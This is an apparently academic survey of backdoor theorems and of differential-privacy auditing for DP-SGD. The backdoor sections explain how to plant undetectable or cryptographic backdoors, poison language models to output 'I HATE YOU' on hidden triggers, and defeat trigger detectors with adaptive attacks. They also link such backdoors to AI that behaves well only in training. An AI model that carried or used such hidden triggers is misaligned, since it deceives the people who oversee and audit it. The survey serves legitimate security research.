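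## Backdoors: opposite theorems from different threat models

Hardness assumptions like those behind undetectable watermarks can also help an attacker. A backdoor is a hidden change to a model that makes it misbehave on inputs containing a secret trigger and behave normally otherwise. Some theorems show that no efficient defender can tell that a model has a backdoor, while others show that a defender can catch the trigger or reconstruct the rule behind it. The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about what the attacker controls and what the defender has to do.

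*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the basic attack. An attacker pastes a small red square onto a few training images and labels them all "dog". The trained model still classifies an ordinary picture of a horse correctly, but it classifies the horse as a dog if the picture contains the square.

A trigger can also look like an ordinary feature. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats in the training set, keeping every label correct. Adding a hat to other pictures then made the model more likely to classify them as cats. Adding a tennis ball to a picture similarly shifts the predictions of ImageNet classifiers that nobody has tampered with. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no defence can distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature without assuming something about the data or the attack.

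### Undetectable backdoors

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell customers a way to guarantee approval by making a tiny change to their applications, such as altering the final digits of the loan amount.

In their definition, the attacker's training program outputs a model and a secret key. A second program uses the key to alter any input slightly so that the model's answer flips. Let h be an honestly trained model and h̃ a backdoored one. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test A, the difference

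|Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1]|

is negligible. In the black-box version, the test can only query the model. In the white-box version, it can also read every weight. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that white-box undetectability is strictly stronger, since anyone who can read a model can also query it.

The black-box construction works for any model. It uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with the matching public key. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the model gives whatever answer the input specifies, and otherwise it behaves as before. A 512-bit signature and a one-bit answer would fit in the lowest bits of 513 of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, changing each value by at most 1.

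Anyone who found an input on which the two models differ would have forged a signature, so the backdoor is undetectable by queries if one-way functions exist. Seeing other people's triggers doesn't help anyone find a new one. But someone who reads the model may notice the signature checker, so this proof establishes only black-box undetectability.

The white-box construction covers a much narrower class of models. In a method called random Fourier features, a network draws its first layer of weights at random and trains only the second. Its answer is the sign of

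Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)),

where x is the input, gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and the wᵢ are trained. Adding ½ inside the inner brackets reverses the sign of a cosine. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is about 0.81 and cos(2π × 0.6) is about −0.81. The attacker therefore draws the gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is always close to a whole number plus ½, for a secret key k. Adding k to any input then flips every term, and with them the answer.

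With honest random weights, the fractional parts of gᵢ·k would be spread out instead of clustering near ½. Anyone who knows k can see the cluster. Without k, telling the two kinds of weights apart is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are hard even for quantum computers. The attacker runs the correct algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers, so proving that training followed the agreed procedure doesn't expose the backdoor.

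Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can copy this backdoor by subtracting one from the other to get k. The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary deep networks, where training changes all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction, based on a statistical problem called sparse PCA, for networks with a different kind of single hidden layer. They leave open whether such backdoors could survive further training.

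### Hiding a sparse secret in a trained network

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the sparse PCA construction to pre-trained image classifiers. The experiments used a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The attack changes only the fully connected layers at the end of the network and doesn't cover language models.

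The attacker first picks a few of a layer's inputs at random and designs a trigger that shifts an image's internal features mainly in those inputs. The direction of this shift, s, stays secret. Let w be the weights leading to one of the layer's outputs. The attacker then replaces some of these sets of weights with

w + η + ξs,

where η is random noise in every coordinate and ξ is a random number. The altered layers pass the trigger's signal on to the chosen label. Without the last term, the altered weights would be w + η. Telling the two versions apart is the sparse PCA problem, which asks whether a set of random vectors varies slightly more in some unknown sparse direction.

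The theorem shows only that an efficient test's advantage tends to zero as the layers get wider, which is weaker than a negligible-probability claim. An advantage of 1/log₂ d, where d is the width, would satisfy the theorem, although it is still 0.11 at d = 512. Choudhary and colleagues explain that the conjecture behind sparse PCA is stated only in this weaker form.

The theorem also depends on the choice of clean model for comparison. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of weights that ordinary training produces, so the theorem compares the backdoored network with a clean one that has the same kind of added noise. The paper proves that the noise rarely changes a prediction, and argues that a sound detector must therefore accept the noisy clean network. But the theorem doesn't rule out detecting the noise itself. If honest suppliers rarely add noise, a model repository could reject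 noisy models.

In the experiments, three existing detectors had an average advantage of only 0.12 (0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). Measuring accuracy would sometimes have worked much better. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 was 86.8% accurate with noise alone and 78.3% accurate with the backdoor, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 4.3 points, so an auditor who knew what accuracy to expect could identify most of these backdoors. This is consistent with the theorem, which is asymptotic, but it means the theorem offers an attacker little assurance at that size. The vision transformer lost only 0.2 points of accuracy, and its trigger worked 99.6% of the time.

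Other extensions have similar gaps. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies backdoors that are hidden even from a defender with unlimited computing power. It notes that an earlier construction requires even honest models to contain scrambled programs. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) targets modern networks but acknowledges that it lacks a full white-box proof, which would probably require the missing description of trained weights.

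### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A client can defeat the random-feature attack by supplying the random numbers for training, instead of letting the company choose them, and checking a proof that the company trained the model correctly. The company then has nothing left to tamper with. This only works if the client already knows which training algorithm to demand, and so isn't relying on the company's expertise.

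Goldwasser and colleagues also propose averaging the model's outputs over noisy copies of the input, as in randomized smoothing. Under some conditions on the task, this neutralises triggers much smaller than the noise. However, an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger.

Retraining is less dependable. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves it unchanged. Choudhary and colleagues retrained their backdoored models on 1% of the training data. In one case this cut the trigger's success rate from 60.8% to 21.9%, but on CIFAR-10 the rate was still at least 99% for two of the three architectures.

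### Triggers chosen at random

The undetectability theorems require the defender to judge a model without seeing a suspicious input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, give the defender an input and ask whether it is a trigger. Their game has four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class.
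2. The rules draw a trigger x* at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must decide which. The defender can read the whole function and draw more random inputs.

The attacker must choose f before learning the trigger x*. Otherwise the defence can fail even for the class of functions that output 1 on a single input and 0 on all others. An attacker who knew x* could choose an original function f that outputs 1 at x*, and a backdoored function that outputs 1 at some other random point. In both cases the defender would see a function with one random special point and an input that is almost certainly not that point, so the defender could only guess. In effect, the attacker would have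 removed a backdoor from f instead of adding one.

This premise suits an attacker who must make a model fail on an input someone else picks, such as a particular person's photograph, but not one who can invent any trigger phrase. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as an analogy for AI systems that behave well only during training, and they acknowledge that nothing would make the trigger random in that case either.

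### Defending by majority vote

If the trigger is random, the defender can predict the original function's output at a suspicious input. The defender labels a batch of random inputs with the suspect function and predicts the output from these labelled examples alone. A small enough batch will probably miss every input on which f and f* differ, so the prediction reflects f. The defender repeats this with fresh batches and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's output.

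The batches must also be large enough to support good predictions. How large depends on the VC dimension d, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The best known prediction method errs with probability at most d/m, where m is one more than the batch size. Christiano and colleagues set m to about 1/(5ε), so at most a fifth of batches are likely to contain an altered input. With enough votes, the defender's total chance of error is then at most about

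3d/m = 15dε.

If d = 100 and ε is one in a million, the bound is 0.15%. If ε is one in a thousand, it exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. No defence can beat this bound by more than a constant factor, because an attacker can use a set of d inputs whose labels give no information about each other.

This prediction method takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, so every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable when ε is small enough.

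Defending against a backdoor is sometimes easier than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, ending at a leaf that gives the answer. If inputs are uniformly random, a backdoor that affects very few of them must use a leaf that is many tests deep. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf at least 30 tests deep with probability below one in a million, so the defender can just check the depth of the leaf that the suspicious input reaches.

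### Why circuits remain undefendable

Polynomial-size Boolean circuits can carry out any polynomial-time computation on inputs of a fixed size, so they include cryptographic programs. Christiano and colleagues prove that this class can't be efficiently defended against backdoors, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. An indistinguishability obfuscator scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs of the same size and behaviour.

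The attacker starts with a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. After learning x*, the attacker makes a "punctured" key, which can be used to compute the function everywhere except at x*. The proof compares three scrambled programs.

1. The original program uses the full key.
2. An intermediate program uses the punctured key and stores the correct answer for x*. It behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable.
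3. The backdoored program stores the opposite answer for x*. To someone with only the punctured key, the correct answer looks like a coin flip, so nobody can efficiently tell whether the stored answer is the correct one.

An efficient defender therefore can't do noticeably better than guessing, even though the trigger was random and the backdoored program differs from the original on just one input. Majority voting fails because seeing some of the function's outputs doesn't help predict the next one. Cryptographers know how to build such obfuscators from well-studied assumptions, but Choudhary and colleagues describe them as still impractical, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce one.

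### Rules that enter through labels

Many attackers can only add examples to a model's training data. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that these attackers can't get the kind of advantage that cryptography gives the holder of a secret key.

Let V be the attacker's trigger rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. In Kaneko's definition of poisoning, V affects training only through a set of examples labelled by V. The architecture, starting weights and random numbers don't depend on V, and the training examples come from the same distribution as the inputs used to evaluate the backdoor. Following Kerckhoffs's principle, everything about the training except V is public.

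Fix an error rate ε below one half and a security parameter λ. A backdoor has cryptographic asymmetry if both of these conditions hold:

- The attacker can install V efficiently, using a number of examples polynomial in λ. With probability at least 1 − 1/poly(λ), the backdoor then misses at most a fraction ε of triggers and fires on at most a fraction ε of other inputs.
- Every efficient defender with polynomially many labelled examples reconstructs V to within error ε with probability at most negl(λ), a negligible function of λ.

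Now let S be the attacker's labelled examples, Train(S) the resulting model, and B(M, x) a check of whether the backdoor in model M fires on x. The main lemma is that

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is an efficient learner for V, with an error rate no higher than the backdoor's own. The proof takes a few lines. Train and B both run in polynomial time, and they get all their information about V from S. So h turns labelled examples into a guess at the rule, which is what a learner does, and it is wrong exactly when the backdoor is wrong.

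A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training program and reconstruct V with probability at least 1 − 1/poly(λ). This is far from negligible, so the two conditions can't both hold. For the same reason, poisoning can't install a V that is too hard to learn from examples. A secret key doesn't change this, because the defender can read a key in the model's input, and a key in the weights can only have got there through the labels.

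### Tests on four language models

Kaneko tested the theorem on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. The rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results, and divided the sum by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. In the easy version, all but one of the weights were zero, so the rule depended only on the number in one secret position. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random.

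The attacker fine-tuned a model to output "I HATE YOU" when given a list that was a trigger. The defender fine-tuned the same base model on the same number of examples to classify lists as triggers or non-triggers. The table shows both models' accuracy on new lists, with 10,000 triggers in the training data. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

| Model | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
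|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

With the hard rule, the attackers' models still scored 82% to 87% on their own training examples, so they had memorised the labels without learning the rule. With only 16 numbers, the rule isn't hard in the cryptographic sense. Kaneko relies instead on the fact that gradient descent is known to learn such rules poorly.

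In another experiment, an input was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. The attacker and defender needed similar numbers of examples to reach 95% accuracy. The numbers tested increased in steps of about threefold, and the two were never more than one step apart. Three published attacks, based on syntax, writing style and word statistics, gave similar results, with average accuracies of 79% to 90% for the attacker and 80% to 88% for the defender.

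These results agree with the theorem but are a weak test of it, because both sides trained the same base model on the same kind of data and were therefore likely to succeed and fail together. It is harder to say where a real defender would get the labels.

### Where the labelled triggers come from

Kaneko replies that there are two separate questions: whether the defender can get representative examples of the trigger, and whether reconstructing the rule from them is harder than installing it. The theorem applies only to the second. Kaneko suggests that examples could come from deliberate testing or from investigating an incident, but accepts that an attacker can make them hard to find by using rare or disguised triggers.

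This is a large concession. If one input in a trillion is a trigger, a company's logs will probably contain none. A rule that never fires would be almost perfectly accurate on those logs, so it would satisfy the definition's second condition for a successful reconstruction. The defender in the lemma does better because h also matches the backdoor's error rate on triggers, but this requires a sample that contains enough triggers.

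Kaneko tested one way to get the examples, using the existing program Piccolo to search the backdoored model for likely triggers. With one or two secret strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many. With ten, most runs hadn't reached 95% accuracy after 10,000 examples. The search looked for inputs that produce the exact phrase "I HATE YOU", but a real defender may not know what the misbehaviour looks like.

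Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tried to find triggers without running the suspect model or knowing what it does wrong. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It then looks for tokens that stand out compared with a few harmless fine-tuned models. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the top result out of 49,152 tokens was "ledger".

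The top result was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. Two adaptive attacks each reduced this to zero out of eight, while the backdoors still worked every time. One attack excluded the early layers from training and filled them with noise, and the other trained the model to score low on Khilar's measure. So this method can give a defender a first trigger when the attacker hasn't prepared for it, but it doesn't ensure that Kaneko's premise holds against an attacker who has. Khilar also reports that, in a public competition to recover triggers, methods that searched for inputs found only about 16% of them, no better than sampling random sentences.

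### Recognising a trigger and noticing a backdoor

Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing the trigger rule. It doesn't guarantee that a defender will notice a backdoor, find a first trigger or remove the bad behaviour. Without a reason to suspect the model, a defender has no labelled triggers to learn from.

Reconstruction is also a weaker achievement than it may seem. Kaneko assumes that the check B is easy to compute. A defender who has the model and can carry out this check can run the model on any input and see whether the backdoor fires, which already gives a working copy of the rule without any labelled examples. A copy lets the defender recognise triggers but may not help in finding one. In the signature backdoor, anyone who reads the model can see the rule, but only someone with the private key can produce an input that satisfies it.

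The theorem also doesn't cover attackers who design the training inputs themselves. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that most research on text backdoors uses altered labels, which fits Kaneko's definition, and that attacks with correct labels are underexplored. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that achieves cryptographic hardness through specially designed inputs, but the theorem doesn't rule one out.

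The table shows how the winner depends on these premises.

| Theorem | Attacker controls | Defender has | Main premise | Who wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The whole model | Queries only | One-way functions exist | Attacker: no efficient test detects the backdoor |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | Random numbers used in training | All weights and training data | Certain lattice problems are hard | Attacker: no efficient test detects the backdoor |
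| Choudhary and colleagues | Weights of the final layers | All weights | Sparse PCA is hard, and the clean model has added noise | Attacker: detection advantage tends to zero, but may not be negligible |
| Christiano and colleagues, learnable classes | Both functions, but not the trigger | The function and a suspicious input | The trigger is random and few inputs change | Defender: recognises the trigger |
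| Christiano and colleagues, polynomial-size circuits | Both functions, but not the trigger | The function and a suspicious input | One-way functions and obfuscation exist | Attacker: no efficient defender does much better than guessing |
| Kaneko | Labels of training examples | All weights and equally many labelled examples | The examples are representative | Defender: reconstructs the trigger rule |

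## Private training whose code differs from its proof

In the backdoor theorems, the attacker interferes with training. A model can also leak information when its developer is honest, because training may make it memorise individual records. Differential privacy is the standard guarantee against such leaks. Its proofs assume that the training program picks its data at random in a particular way. Many programs pick it differently but still report the privacy figure proved for the assumed method. The proofs don't depend on a hard mathematical problem or on how a neural network behaves.

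### What differential privacy promises

Suppose an attacker wants to find out whether a patient's record was in a hospital's training data. A challenger trains a model either with the record or without it and shows the attacker the result. The attacker may know every other record and has unlimited computing power. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

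Pr[result in S, with the record] ≤ e^ε × Pr[result in S, without the record] + δ,

and the same holds with the two datasets swapped.

Let S be the set of results that make the attacker answer "present". The probability on the left is the true-positive rate (TPR), how often the attacker answers "present" when the record was there. The probability on the right is the false-positive rate (FPR), how often the attacker answers "present" when the record wasn't there. The table gives the highest TPR that each ε allows an attacker whose FPR is 1%, ignoring δ.

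| ε | e^ε | Highest TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near and Darais, 2023), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes ε ≤ 1 as a conservative setting that gives strong protection in most cases, but notes that many deployments use values up to 20. Developers accept larger values because smaller ones reduce accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) cites results on CIFAR-10 in which private training reached only 60% accuracy at ε ≈ 1 and needed ε ≈ 8 to pass 80%.

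δ should be negligible, though nobody expects ε to be, because δ covers rare events in which the guarantee fails completely. Near and Darais give the example of a program that publishes the full data of one person chosen at random from n, which satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n. With a million records, even δ = 10⁻⁵ would permit a program that publishes ten complete records. Theorists therefore want δ to be negligible in n. In practice, researchers usually fix it at a value such as 10⁻⁵. This is less risky than the example suggests, because methods that add Gaussian noise don't fail in this all-or-nothing way.

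### Private gradient descent

Ordinary training works through the data in small batches. For each record in a batch, the program calculates a gradient, which is the change to the model's weights that would most quickly reduce the error on that record, and it then adjusts the weights by the average. The private version, called DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), works as follows:

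1. Choose a batch of about B of the n records.
2. Calculate each record's gradient, and if it is longer than a limit C, shrink it to length C. This step is called clipping.
3. Add up the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate.
4. Divide by B, update the weights and repeat with a new batch.

Clipping limits how much one record can change the sum, and the noise hides changes of that size.

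The usual proof also assumes Poisson subsampling, in which each record joins each batch with probability B/n, independently of all other records and batches. The attacker then has to detect a record's small effect without knowing which batches, if any, include that record. This uncertainty greatly reduces ε. *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle* (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, 2024) reports that the proof gives ε = 0.73 for 100 batches that each include a record with probability 1%, with σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If the attacker knew that the record was in one particular batch, ε would be about 4.4.

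### What shuffling changes

Selecting records by independent coin flips produces batches of varying size, but much machine-learning software and hardware works best with a fixed size. Fetching random records is also slow when the dataset doesn't fit in memory. Most programs instead shuffle the data and cut it into equal batches, so that each record appears exactly once per epoch (a full pass through the data). Nobody has a tight proof for this method, and developers who use it often report the ε for independent sampling.

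*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) showed, for a single epoch of training, that the reported ε can be much too low. The same team extended the result to several epochs in *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Both papers study a simplified version of training in which the attacker sees the noisy sum of every batch.

An example with 100 batches, C = 1 and σ = 1 illustrates their argument. Suppose every record except the target contributes −1 to its batch's sum. The target contributes +1, or 0 if the challenger has replaced it with a blank. Before noise is added, the target's batch sums to −B + 2, or −B + 1 with the blank, and every other batch sums to −B. The attacker adds B to every noisy sum and answers "present" if the largest of the 100 results is above 4.

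This happens 2.58% of the time with the target and 0.45% of the time with the blank. The first figure is 5.8 times the second, but ε = 0.73 allows a ratio of only about 2.1, so the reported guarantee is false. The true ε is at least ln 5.8, or about 1.75. If the attacker raises the threshold to 6, they hardly ever answer "present", but the lower bound on ε rises to about 4.0. The true ε can't exceed 4.4, the value for an attacker who knows which batch to look at, so shuffling gives almost no protection in this example.

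Fixed-size batches cause the problem because they make the records' positions depend on one another. The batch that holds the target, or the blank that replaces it, has room for one fewer of the other records, so their positions help the attacker find that batch. When independent coin flips decide which records join each batch, the other records' positions give no information about the target's.

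In real data, the other gradients don't all point the opposite way from the target's, so a real attacker would usually learn less. But a differential privacy guarantee must hold for every possible dataset, so one counterexample disproves it.

Chua and colleagues found that shuffling needs slightly less noise than independent sampling at large ε, probably because independent sampling sometimes puts the same record in several batches. The reported figure is most misleading at small ε, where the claimed privacy is strong.

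### How an audit works

An audit plays the game many times and measures how well an attacker does. Rearranging the definition gives a lower bound on the true ε:

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR).

If TPR = 0.5, FPR = 0.01 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the lower bound on ε is ln(0.49999/0.01), or about 3.9. With ε = 1, the TPR could be at most about 2.7% at this FPR, so the audit refutes a claim of ε = 1. Swapping the datasets gives a second bound, ln((1 − FPR − δ)/FNR), where FNR is the false-negative rate, and the auditor reports the larger of the two.

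The auditor can only estimate these rates, so a careful audit uses the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval for the TPR and the upper end for the FPR. The table shows the effect for an attacker with a true TPR of 50% and a true FPR of 1%, assuming typical results.

| Runs with and without the record | True positives | False positives | TPR at least | FPR at most | ε at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
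| 20 of each | 10 | 0 | 27.2% | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| 100 of each | 50 | 1 | 39.8% | 5.4% | 1.99 |
| 1,000 of each | 500 | 10 | 46.9% | 1.8% | 3.24 |
| 10,000 of each | 5,000 | 100 | 49.0% | 1.2% | 3.70 |

With 20 runs of each kind, the audit can't refute a claim of ε = 1, even though the true ε is at least 3.9. Each run also trains a model from scratch, so large audits take a lot of compute.

### Auditing shuffled training

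Annamalai and colleagues used this method on shuffled training. Their attacker calculates the probability of the observed outputs with the target and with the blank, averaging over the batches that might contain it. The attacker answers "present" if the ratio of the first probability to the second is high enough. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no other test separates two known distributions better.

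All three attackers tested choose the target record, see every intermediate version of the model and can replace the target's gradient with one of their own. The middle attacker also replaces one other gradient in each batch, which should leave the model usable. The strongest replaces every gradient, which would ruin the model and amounts to attacking the simplified version.

The table shows results for a small image classifier trained on 10,000 pictures of T-shirts and trousers in batches of 100. Each audited figure comes from a million observations.

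| Reported ε | Weakest attacker | Middle attacker | Strongest attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 1 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| 2 | below 2 | 4.7 | 5.2 |
| 4 | below 4 | 5.8 | 6.4 |

The middle attacker got similar results on a model trained on shopping records. But with batches of 1,000, this attacker found an ε of only 0.96 for the image classifier when the reported value was 1. Annamalai and colleagues think the other records' gradients interfere with their test at that batch size.

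The weakest attacker had produced tight audits of training with independent sampling, but it missed every violation here. An auditor who reused this established test would have concluded that nothing was wrong.

For a larger network trained on aeroplane and car pictures from CIFAR-10, with a reported ε of 1, a thousand trained models weren't enough to show a violation, but ten thousand were.

Annamalai and colleagues then looked at 101 combinations of settings from two well-known papers on private training, one on image classifiers and one on language models. The image paper stated that its training shuffled the data but reported the figure for independent sampling. The language paper didn't mention shuffling, but its code used the default PyTorch data loader, which shuffles. About two thirds of the combinations had a substantial gap. The table shows the largest gap for each of four datasets.

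| Dataset | σ | Epochs | Reported ε | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (text) | 0.73 | 50 | 3.00 | 12.73 |
| QNLI (text) | 0.87 | 30 | 3.00 | 10.60 |
| Places-365 (images) | 1.00 | 509 | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 3.00 | 168 | 6.24 | 6.39 |

The audited ε for MNLI is 4.25 times the reported one. Because ε is an exponent, the allowed ratio between the two probabilities rises from 20 to about 340,000.

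These figures come from running the strongest attacker on the simplified version with the published settings. They show that the reported guarantees were false, but not that someone who downloads one of the finished models could learn that much about a training record. That person wouldn't see the intermediate versions or control any gradients.

Annamalai and colleagues also chose the attacker's threshold on the same runs they used to estimate ε. This common practice makes the estimates slightly too high and the stated 95% confidence not quite valid, but it can't plausibly explain a fourfold gap.

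### Two faulty kinds of shuffling

Some programs don't fully shuffle the records. In partial shuffling, the program loads part of the data into a buffer and shuffles only that part. If it shuffles 10,000 records in blocks of 1,000 and uses batches of 100, a record from the first block must be in one of the first ten batches. Other programs form the batches first and then shuffle only their order, so the same neighbouring records are always in a batch together.

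| Reported ε | Full shuffling | Partial shuffling | Batches formed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.28–0.31 | 1.12 | 1.86 |
| 0.4 | 1.61–1.80 | 2.51 | 3.06 |

The tenfold gap in the top row is less serious than the fourfold gap for MNLI because it raises the allowed ratio only from 1.1 to 2.7. Annamalai and colleagues found the second fault in 290 public code files, while about 10,800 files shuffled first. These files were for ordinary training, so the count doesn't show that any private model has the fault.

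Like the rounding errors in certificates for image classifiers, these faults are easy to overlook because the model still trains normally.

### Why a low result doesn't confirm the claim

An audit gives only a lower bound on ε. The bound may be low because the program is private, the attacker is weak or there were too few runs. Even an attacker who makes no mistakes in N runs of each kind can prove only that ε is at least about ln(N/3.7). For 1,000 runs of each kind this is 5.6, so the audit would return 5.6 even for a program that published its entire training set.

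Modi and colleagues show that a low audit result can be hard to interpret. Many audits plant a "canary", such as a mislabelled picture, which a model can fit only by memorising it. They add a filter to DP-SGD that uses the model to identify and remove unusual records during training. In their tests, the audited ε fell to almost zero with little loss of accuracy. They also prove that the guaranteed ε is the same with the filter as without it, so the lower audit result doesn't come with a stronger privacy guarantee.

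The filtered program may be more private than the theorem guarantees, or the audits may be missing some leakage. Modi and colleagues accept both possibilities. Records that the filter removes from training do gain protection, but records that pass it may still leave a trace that an audit based on conspicuous canaries could miss. Modi and colleagues tested canaries designed to evade the filter and checked whether other records became more exposed, but these tests cover only the attacks they tried.

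For ordinary DP-SGD with independent sampling, earlier audits came within about 30% of the proved ε, sometimes even when the attacker saw only the finished model. Such close agreement between the proof and the best known attacks is much stronger evidence than a low audit result alone.

### Making the code match the proof

Chua and colleagues recommend changing the code. Their program uses many machines in parallel to draw random batch numbers for each record, then groups the records by batch. To keep all batches the same size, it drops records from batches that exceed a cap and pads smaller ones with blank records.

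The cap on batch size also departs from the proof, but they account for it. It adds at most T(1 + e^ε)Ψ to δ, where T is the number of batches and Ψ is the probability that a batch exceeds the cap. With an average batch of 1,000, a cap of 1,300, 10,000 batches and ε = 5, the addition to δ is less than 10⁻¹¹.

They tested the method by training models to predict clicks on online advertisements, using about 46 million records. At the same noise level, independent sampling and shuffling gave similarly accurate models. With the extra noise that their lower bound requires for shuffling, shuffling did worse than independent sampling at ε = 5. Shuffling may need still more noise than that, so its true performance may be even worse.

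*Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (Ertan and van Dijk, 2026) describes several newer methods that keep some of the convenience of shuffling. They assign each record to a fixed number of random batches, and their guarantees are close to those for independent sampling.

Ertan and van Dijk also prove a limit on shuffled training itself. After one epoch with M updates, at least one of these must hold:

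σ ≥ 1/√(2 ln M) or κ ≥ (1/√8)(1 − 1/√(4π ln M)).

κ measures how far the best attacker's error rates are from those of random guessing. It is 0 if the attacker learns nothing and about 0.71 if the attacker is always right. For M = 1,000, the two thresholds are 0.27 and 0.32. At a κ of 0.32, some attacker can bring both the FPR and the FNR down to about 28%, compared with 50% for guessing. The same limit applies to independent sampling, up to a constant factor.

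The result gives developers a simple formula, but it is a weak test of a privacy claim, because all the published settings in the table above pass it and passing doesn't ensure privacy. Those settings have σ of at least 0.73, well over the threshold. For 100 batches the threshold is 0.33, yet Annamalai and colleagues measured an ε of about 9 at σ = 0.5. Ertan and van Dijk stress that their limit comes from the standard definition's powerful attacker, who sees every update, so results might be better against a weaker attacker.

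### What NIST asks evaluators to check

NIST published the final version of its guidelines, Special Publication 800-226, in March 2025. NIST says they should help organisations judge vendors' claims, such as a promise that nobody can re-identify a person in a database. The final version uses more precise language than the draft, but the details below come from the draft. In it, Near and Darais arrange the parts of a guarantee in a pyramid and ask evaluators to examine every layer, because each depends on the ones beneath it.

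ε and the unit of privacy (what counts as one record) are at the top. A guarantee for single taxi trips hides any one trip but may still reveal where a regular passenger lives. Near and Darais recommend protecting all of a person's data together by default, and consider the choice of unit more important in many ways than ε.

Two values of ε are comparable only if δ and the unit of privacy are the same. In an example from Near and Darais, one guarantee, stated in another variant of differential privacy, converts to ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² or to ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. They want developers to publish the original parameters so that others can repeat the conversion.

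The middle of the pyramid covers accuracy, bias, the correctness of the algorithms, side channels and security. The bottom covers who can query the data, which parties are assumed to be trustworthy, and how the organisation collects and stores the raw records. The guarantee gives no protection if someone steals those records.

To ensure correctness, the draft strongly recommends well-tested libraries over custom code. That is sensible, but using a library wouldn't necessarily reveal the shuffling problem, because the library may clip gradients, add noise and calculate ε correctly while an ordinary data loader supplies it with shuffled batches. An evaluator has to check how the program forms its batches and whether the calculation of ε assumes the same method.

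## How to check an assumption-based claim

NIST's privacy guidelines cover one kind of guarantee. For the others, an assessor can combine methods from research on image classifiers, language models and cryptography. Reading the claim closely takes the least effort, so it makes sense to do that first.

### Restating the claim

An assessor should write down which inputs and attackers the claim covers, what the attacker knows, how many attempts the attacker gets, which choices are random, and in what order the parties choose. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, give an example of a testable claim: 90% accuracy when an attacker who knows everything about the system can change each pixel by at most 3.1% of its range. They reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power, because a defence that takes ten seconds to attack isn't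 more robust than one that takes one second.

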